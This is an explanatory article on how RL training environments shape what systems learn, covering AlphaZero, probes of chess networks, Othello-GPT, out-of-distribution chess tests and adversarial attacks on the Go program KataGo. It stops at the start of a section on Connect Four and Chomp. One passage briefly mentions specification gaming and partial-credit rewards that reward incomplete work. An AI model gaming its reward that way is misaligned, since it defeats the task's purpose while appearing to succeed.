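# How a system's training environment shapes what it learns and how far its skills transfer

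## Training inside a simulated environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, observes the result, and receives a numerical reward, which training pushes it to increase. The real or simulated world in which this happens is its training environment. Researchers have trained programs on board games since the 1950s. They later added video games and simulated robots, and more recently AI companies have begun to train language models in software sandboxes and mock workplaces.

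What a system learns through reinforcement learning depends on what it observes in its training environment and what it is rewarded for there. The resulting skill may not work outside that environment.

### States, actions and reward

An environment has four parts. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next; in noughts and crosses, it is the marks on the nine squares. The actions are the moves the learner can make, such as putting a cross on any empty square. The transition rules give the next state, or the probabilities of several next states, for each state and action. In noughts and crosses, the next state includes the opponent's reply, so for the learner, the opponent's habits are part of the transition rules. The reward in this game is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or an unfinished game.

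In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of RL environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) prefer to use "environment" only for states, actions and transition rules. They assign the reward, the starting states and the ending condition to a separate "task". Common usage puts all of it under "environment", which is simpler, but the split makes it easy to see that a skill can fail when only the reward changes. If three in a row lost a game of tic-tac-toe instead of winning it, the board, the legal moves and their effects would stay the same, but a player who had mastered the ordinary game would play badly.

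A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. To compare policies, RL adds up the rewards that follow from time $t$ onwards, usually with a discount for delay. The sum is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Crosses needs at least three moves to win, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a win on the third move gives a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ from the start of the game, and a win on the fourth gives 0.729. With $\gamma = 1$, the two wins count the same. The opponent may vary and the policy may choose moves at random, so training tries to maximize the expected discounted return, $\mathbb{E}[G_0]$, which is the average return over the games the policy would play. A policy that wins on the third move half the time and otherwise draws has an expected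 return of 0.405.

The reward arrives only at the end, so the learner needs some way to credit the earlier moves. One method keeps a table with an estimated value for every position, and after each move shifts the estimate for the earlier position $s$ a little towards the estimate for the later one $s'$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

If a position has an estimated value of 0, the next position is a win worth 1, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the earlier position's estimate rises to 0.1. Over many games, the estimates for positions further back rise too. With suitable step sizes, the method finds the best play against the opponent it trained with. That play may include traps that only a careless opponent falls into, and nothing in training would reveal this weakness.

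Larger games have too many positions to store in a table. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on RL in games, puts the number of legal positions at about $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{170}$ for Go. Programs for such games replace the table with a neural network, which has to produce sensible outputs for positions that did not come up in training.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the standard example of this kind of training. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own. AlphaZero learns by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. It starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights, but no human games.

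Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and a number $v$ that estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to +1, though both outputs are uninformative at first.

Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations. In training, it runs 800 simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. At each branch, the search favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has seldom tried. The number of times it explored each move available in the current position then gives a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually better than the network's own because the search has used the rules to look ahead and may have found, for example, that a tempting capture loses the queen four moves later.

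The program picks moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules then settle the outcome $z$: +1, 0 or −1. Every position in the finished game now supplies a training example with two targets, the search's probabilities and the actual result. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

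The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages very large weights. The updated network then plays the next games. Its first guesses are now better, so the search that starts from them is also better and produces better targets.

Plaat estimates that search adds around 2,000 Elo points to the strength of the finished AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor. On the Elo rating scale, a chess beginner stands near 800 and a professional near 2,400. Plaat also credits self-play with creating a natural curriculum. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the problems start easy and get harder as the learner improves.

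Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate 44 million games of self-play and 64 more to train the network. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. Whatever the network learned to represent internally came from the rules, its own games and their results.

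### Board games as training worlds

Chess suits this loop better than most activities do, including ordinary office work such as settling a disputed invoice with a supplier.

Chess has complete rules, so AlphaZero's search can work out exactly which position follows from any sequence of moves. Nobody can write such rules for how a supplier will react to a stiff email. Plaat makes the same contrast with cooking a meal and falling in love, where the goals and rules are often implicit.

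Both chess players also see everything that matters. The board doesn't show a few facts, such as whether castling is still legal, so AlphaZero receives these as extra inputs. By contrast, the facts behind the invoice may be in a colleague's inbox or in the memory of someone who has left the company. Some games hide information too. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, and players of the video game StarCraft can't see most of the map. When information is hidden, a good policy has to remember what it has seen and infer the rest.

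Practising chess takes only computing time. A lost game harms nobody and the board can be reset, whereas the employee gets one attempt at resolving the invoice dispute with this supplier. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), lists three conditions for a task that an AI system can practise: it must be resettable, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and "rewardable" by some automatic process. The invoice dispute meets none of these conditions unless someone builds a simulation of it.

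Finally, a chess game has an unambiguous result. If the employee saves the company £400 but annoys a supplier it will need next year, whether that counts as a success depends on who judges it and when. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out that many important tasks are only partly checkable because they have several requirements or no single right answer. They had a language model mark each response against a checklist, which raised scores on a test of instruction-following by up to 11.1 points, though they warn that partial credit can reward incomplete work. Any such substitute for the real aim leaves room for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal terms of the reward but defeats its purpose.

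*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes this as a general pattern. Earlier RL agents mastered simulations, which are closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but did not cross the gap to reality. The public record of AI progress may understate that gap. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that virtually all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify, which would make them more like the chess example than the invoice example.

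### Language models and automatic checkers

A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal before RL begins. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a recent case in detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and other material, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. This training gave the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language.

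During post-training, the team used RL to train five specialist versions of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when to abstain). Each version acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine, or a simulated user. A program called a verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the specialists into one model and used demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

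The definitions from noughts and crosses also apply here. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token. When the model calls a tool, the environment adds the tool's output to the text. The reward comes from the checker.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives the clearest account of the checking step in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its R1-Zero model the reward came from simple rules. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave further credit for laying out the response in the required format. The model produced 16 responses to each question, and training compared them with one another. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, received the score

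$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignoring the credit for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one update. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in all.

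The starting figure matters as much as the final one. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, and comparing them provides no training signal. R1-Zero could learn from hard problems because it could already solve some of them after pretraining. AlphaZero could start from random play because its opponent was equally bad, so it still won some games. This difference makes results from the two kinds of system hard to compare, because when a language model does well on something new after RL, the skill may come from the RL environment or from the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

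### Four distances of generalisation

The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, each weighted by how often it occurs. Generalisation means doing well in situations outside that set. The word covers gaps of very different width, and much confusion about what game-trained systems can do comes from treating them as one. Chess supplies an example of each:

1. A new position. The game begins from the usual layout under the usual rules and reaches a position that never arose in training. This happens constantly. AlphaZero's chess training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, fewer than three billion in total, out of some $10^{47}$.
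2. A new starting layout. In Chess960 a random draw shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The pieces move as before, but the opening positions look unlike anything in ordinary chess.
3. A changed rule. Pawns may now step sideways, or stalemate counts as a win for the side that forces it. The board can look exactly as it did in training while the right move differs.
4. A different activity altogether, such as the disputed invoice. States, actions and reward all change.

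The order reflects how much of the environment changes, but difficulty may not follow it exactly. For example, some rule changes would hardly affect good play. A new rule would also affect AlphaZero's two parts differently. A programmer could give the search the new rule directly, but the network's move probabilities and values would still come from the old game, so the quality of play would depend on how far the search could correct them.

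Transfer is the effect of training in one environment on performance in another, and far transfer is the case where the two share little on the surface. AlphaZero's success at chess, shogi and Go is not evidence of transfer, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights. They used the same algorithm and network design for all three, with nearly the same settings. As Plaat notes, a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. It would need new input and output layers to process a Go board, since its input is a 9 × 9 grid with 362 values at each position and Go needs a 19 × 19 grid with 17. Shogi took twelve hours of training and 24 million games, and Go then took another thirty-four hours and 21 million games.

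## What a system learns from one game with fixed rules

A network trained on a single game could play it well in two different ways. It might have learned general facts, such as a queen being worth more than a knight, and apply them to each new position. Or it might store a huge number of patterns from its training games and match each new position to the closest ones. Both methods would lead to much the same moves in familiar positions, so researchers try to tell them apart by looking inside the network and by testing it on positions unlike those it trained on.

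### Probing a network for concepts

As AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, each of its main layers produces a list of 16,384 numbers, the layer's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a human concept off this list. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops, the probe computes

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

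Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ gives each activation a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ on positions where they know the answer, without changing the network, and then test the probe on other positions. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept from the locations of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the layer.

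McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes for the components of position evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 further concepts. They used positions from 100,000 human games and probed every layer of the network at checkpoints across a million training steps. They also probed the raw board and a network with random weights. These comparisons matter because the board already determines facts such as whether a queen is under attack, so training can't add that information but can make it readable by a simple probe.

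The probes for many concepts did badly until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then improved fast. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that by 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself looks ahead a little, before any search.

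The researchers also tried to predict the network's estimate of the result from the difference in piece counts alone. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting weights settled near the piece values that beginners learn. When the researchers used broader concepts instead, material and space already mattered at 2,000 steps, while king safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000.

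Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between saved copies before seeing the probe results. He found that the 16,000-step copy, which lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step copy, misjudged exchanges of pieces. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the system seemed to improve mainly by judging king safety better. His findings agree with the probe results, which makes it less likely that the order in which the concepts appear is an artefact of the method.

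The match with human chess is incomplete. Probes failed to find some concepts at any stage, especially ones about pawns. They also predicted Stockfish's measure of threats less accurately from later, stronger networks than from earlier ones. Some of what a network learns also depends on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, many players now consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored the other reply nearly as strongly. A trained network's strong preference is therefore weak evidence that the alternative is worse.

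### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed when the network does not represent the concept, or represents it but does not use it. A probe for "the opponent's queen can be captured" might be detecting a signal for "the opponent is about to lose something valuable", which is usually true in the same positions. Or the information might be present in a layer without affecting the move.

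The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what happens to the output. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is awkward in chess because an experimenter can't always change one fact and hold another fixed. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Editing the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces.

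Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) edited AlphaZero's activations directly in the preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They took chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme, and found a vector in the activations for each theme. They then shifted the activations towards a theme's vector and checked how often the network's top move was a correct solution. This could raise the success rate, and vectors that had been more accurate as probes raised it more, so for these themes at least, the vectors affect what the network plays.

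### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts without human labels, in a study published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

They started from AlphaZero's search, which follows many lines of play and settles on one. For a chosen line with activations $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ after $t$ moves, and a rejected line with activations $\mathbf{z}^-_t$, they looked for a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with few non-zero entries such that

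$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Such a vector represents something the chosen plan has more of than the rejected one, or less of if the chosen plan works by avoiding it.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was new by checking whether its vector was easier to rebuild from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

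Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles built on the surviving concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted about four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
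|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this exchange because the advance has exposed the black king, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

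The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also accept that the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts, although players at this level look for such moves anyway. The study had no second group that studied other difficult puzzles, which would have helped to settle this. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

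The filter also shows only that a "new" concept fits AlphaZero's games better than recorded human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. People may have had the idea before, and the grandmasters recognised many of the ingredients. They were mostly surprised by how AlphaZero combined those ingredients, and in which positions.

### Move 37 and the discarded joseki

Go provides better-known examples of play beyond human practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In one, David Silver of DeepMind recalls the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from an early age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought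 the operator had made a mistake. The stone proved important to AlphaGo's win, and Go players now regard the move as reasonable.

A single brilliant move could be luck, but Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, the later program that learned by self-play, is stronger evidence because it covers a whole family of patterns. Joseki are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, which people have refined over a very long time. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero came to play the same joseki that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of variations that people did not know and that professionals now study. It had already found the human sequences it dropped, so missing them does not explain its departures from human practice.

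Silver was describing the team's own program from memory. The program also dropped a joseki without that proving the joseki inferior, as the Ruy Lopez runs show. But the professionals had their own reasons to check the new variations, and they adopted them. Dharna and colleagues also cite 2023 research that found human Go players had improved by breaking with traditional strategies.

These discoveries are still about how to play Go well. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also had the rules from the start, so their success doesn't show whether a network can learn the rules from examples.

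### Learning from move records alone

Othello-GPT is the standard test case for that question. Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced this small language model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It learned to predict the next move in written records of Othello games. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that it was never given a board or the rules.

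Othello suits this purpose better than noughts and crosses. In noughts and crosses, a program could always play legally by naming any square that has not yet been named. In Othello, a player must place a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can change the colour of discs across the board, so a program cannot work out which moves are legal from the list of occupied squares alone.

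Othello-GPT predicts legal moves very reliably, and probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes. This shows that the board representation affects the output, which probing alone can't show.

The first probes had to be nonlinear, more complicated than a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, so the code for the same black disc flips after every turn. When the researchers probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe worked, and they could control the model's moves by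 adding and subtracting vectors. A simple probe may therefore fail only because researchers defined the concept in the wrong terms.

The finding also holds across different models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. The models had learned similar board features. But Li and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games had very different internal representations from one trained on artificially generated games.

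### Coherent and incoherent world models

Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network can represent much of the board correctly and still lack a consistent model of the game (recounted in Balogh and Jelasity, 2026, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*). They pointed out that next-move accuracy is a misleading measure, because a network can score highly even when its model of the game is completely wrong.

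Vafa and colleagues proposed comparing whole sequences of moves. In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the same continuations are then legal. A model that has learned the rules should treat such sequences alike and distinguish between sequences that lead to positions with different legal continuations. The generative models they tested failed to recover the true structure underlying the sequences.

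One weakness of their test is that its result can depend on where the researchers set a cut-off. A language model gives every move some probability, so they have to choose the probability above which a move counts as accepted. But other evidence also supports their conclusion. Karvonen and three co-authors reported in 2024 that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented, and described it as a bag of heuristics. Successful edits to the board representation are compatible with this, because an edit could change the output of many local rules that each cover part of the board.

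### Odd positions, Chess960 and Horde

Another approach is to change the position or the rules and watch how the network plays. For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on about 525 million chess positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Unlike Othello-GPT, this network receives the current board as input. It does not search ahead, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

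Researchers removed two types of position from a chess network's training data: those with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and those with two bishops of one side on the same colour of square. Both types are legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side can become a queen or another piece. All the network's moves were legal on ordinary test positions, compared with 97.2% on the first excluded type, 97.6% on the second, and 96.5% on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal.

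The quality of the moves varied more between types of position. On puzzles with a single good move, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 70.5% of the time in familiar positions and 67.7% in the excluded types. It did so only 2% of the time on the boards full of knights and rooks, although many different moves probably win with that much extra material.

Full games are a harder test. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. On the website Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, which don't help them in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

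The chess variant Horde changes the rules as well as the layout. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96% of the network's moves were still legal, but it finished last in its tournament. Its Lichess rating of 1178 was better than only 8.4% of players. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black's goal was new, but capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess, also served that goal.

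One weakness follows directly from the training environment. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current board as input, so it cannot detect when a position has occurred before, and it often allows draws by repetition.

### Searching for a move that breaks the model

Mészáros and colleagues chose their test positions in advance. Balogh and Jelasity instead built opponents that try to lead the model into making an illegal move. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished, so one counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound.

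Researchers trained 24 models on chess move records, using six collections of games and four training methods. Some collections contained games played by people or strong programs, and others consisted of random legal moves. On test games, the models trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

The strongest opponent played White and made only legal moves. At each turn, it tried every legal move and picked the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each attack began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training games. None of the 24 models was sound, and the best attack succeeded nearly every time against most of them. Against a model trained on ten million random games, the best attack forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent playing at random.

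The attack succeeded much less often against a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, in a little under 39% of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity started games with 30 random legal moves by each side, that figure rose to 86%. They argue that training on purposeful games concentrates the model's predictions on a few sensible moves, which keep the game in positions similar to those it was trained on. Such training also gives the model no way to tell an illegal move from a bad one, since both are absent from its examples.

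Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules of chess do not change at move 151, so these models must have been relying on something tied to the length of the game record.

The study also raises doubts about board probes. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves hardly improved soundness. An opponent designed to confuse the probe was a weak attacker, and when it did force illegal moves from the Lichess model, more than four in five were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

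This seems to conflict with the Othello experiments, where editing the model's internal board did change the moves. The games and models differ, and so do the layers the researchers examined. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts are easy to read in early layers and fade later, perhaps because the network has already used them. The chess models may also use a board representation in earlier layers, which a test of the last layer would miss. Even if they do, that representation was not good enough to keep their moves legal.

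### Legal play, good play and a model of the rules

These experiments support three claims. The strongest evidence is for the claim that a network can learn, from examples alone, to play legally in positions like those it trained on. AlphaZero is not evidence for this claim, because its programmers supplied the rules that its search uses to find legal moves.

AlphaZero is the best evidence that a system trained on one game can learn to play it well, including by finding ideas that people had not found. The chess transformer shows how much good play depends on the layout and the goal staying the same. In Horde, a chess variant that changes both, it made mostly legal moves but played poorly.

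The claim that a network has learned an explicit model of the rules has the least support. Such a model needs a record of the current state and a general procedure for updating it after any move. Othello-GPT's editable internal board is good evidence that a network can keep such a record. To show that it has also learned the procedure, a network would have to make only legal moves in long and unusual games as well as ordinary ones, and none of the 24 chess models did.

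## Mistakes in positions that training never reaches

The chess models that Balogh and Jelasity attacked failed when an opponent steered them into certain positions. AlphaZero-style programs, which are far stronger than any human player, have a similar weakness. They don't make illegal moves, but they can badly misjudge who is winning.

### How an average hides a blunder

Training lowers the average error over the positions that come up in training. If position $s$ makes up a share $d(s)$ of them, and the network's error there is $\varepsilon(s)$, the average is

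$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\varepsilon(s)$$

A position with a tiny $d(s)$ barely affects $L$, however large the error.

Suppose one kind of Go position comes up once in a million games, and the network rates it a certain win (+1) when it is a certain loss (−1). The squared error is 4, the largest possible, so correcting this blunder would remove 4 units of error per million games. Reducing the squared error by 0.001 in an opening position that comes up in one game in ten would remove 100 units per million games. The training objective therefore rewards this refinement 25 times as much as correcting the blunder. There are also few chances to correct the blunder, since such a position would come up about 21 times in AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go.

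Against ordinary opponents, the blunder costs one game in a million. An opponent who can bring the position about at will wins every game.

Networks tend to blunder in rare positions where the habits that work elsewhere give the wrong answer. Rarity alone doesn't cause blunders, since networks usually handle new positions that resemble familiar ones.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play in the AlphaZero style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for its blunders by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses. The adversary started from random weights and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no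 access to the network's weights, but it could get the network's output for any position. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first successful adversary exploited the way games end. A Go game is over when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 247 of 250 games. After its last move, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The adversary's network, which had trained on games like these, estimated its own chance at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. Networks of this type can therefore evaluate such positions, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudged them because its self-play games looked very different.

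The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing and repeated the adversary's training. This time the adversary found a weakness that persists when KataGo searches.

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group is one that forms a ring. The adversary first places a small cluster of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the cluster, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary closes in on the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the cluster inside it, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses near the end, often one move before the capture.

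The ring itself seems to cause the misjudgement. The researchers took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, leaving the best moves and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions very differently once the ring was broken. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that Go programs struggle to judge groups that form a ring, which are normally very rare.

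The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which used 4,096 visits, or steps of search, per move. At that setting, KataGo plays well beyond human strength. With ten million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

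The adversary's success can't come from general skill at Go. It ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and a novice on the research team beat it.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the same server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

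### Three failed defences

Beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack, so training a strong program to do the same ought to be easy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each defended program.

| Defence | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
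|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 97% | – | 10% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions containing rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but further training of the adversary produced a version that won with a larger, oblong ring. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using a trick that doesn't involve a ring. In these games, KataGo gives away two stones that it can recapture only by repeating an earlier position, which the rules forbid. It makes this mistake even though the network has an input that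 marks moves forbidden for this reason.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. After nine rounds it could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not the next one. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended 2022 network.

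A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, beat this version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page of example games, describes how this adversary leads KataGo to build bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. Bamboo joints are normally strong, efficient connections, but in these games they become part of a ring.

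The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its evaluation from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had proposed that such a network learns a local method of judging groups, which fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, by self-play from scratch. It reached roughly the level of the best human players, but it also lost to the ring attack. The attack took substantial compute relative to the defender's training, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo.

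The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But what KataGo learned about one ring did not carry over reliably to rings of other shapes and sizes. A human amateur can handle all of them by capturing the stones inside.

### Why suspicion falls on self-play

The ring attack works against at least six Go programs from different developers. Tseng and colleagues think a shared cause is more likely than six separate ones. The programs have two obvious things in common, convolutional networks and self-play, and the transformer experiment is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause.

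Self-play could produce this weakness because a learner that plays only against copies of itself faces only the attacks it would try. If both copies rate a ring as safe, neither tries hard to capture it. The player with the ring then wins, and the result reinforces the mistaken rating.

Tseng and colleagues argue by elimination. They did not train a strong Go program by another method, and they accept that deep learning in general might be the cause. They suggest trying methods that train a program against a population of different strategies.

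A commenter on *Beyond the board*, an online post about the experiments, offers a different explanation for some of the attacks, which is that the collapse comes too many moves later for the network to detect it. Wang and colleagues have evidence that distance matters. KataGo's fatal mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before when it used ten million, which suggests that the adversary has to set traps further ahead when KataGo searches more deeply. But distance doesn't explain why breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation so much when the rest of the fight stays the same.

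### When self-play records the wrong result

Nobody can say for certain who is winning in most Go positions, so it is hard to check how often self-play confirms a mistake. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used two games that a computer can solve exactly, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

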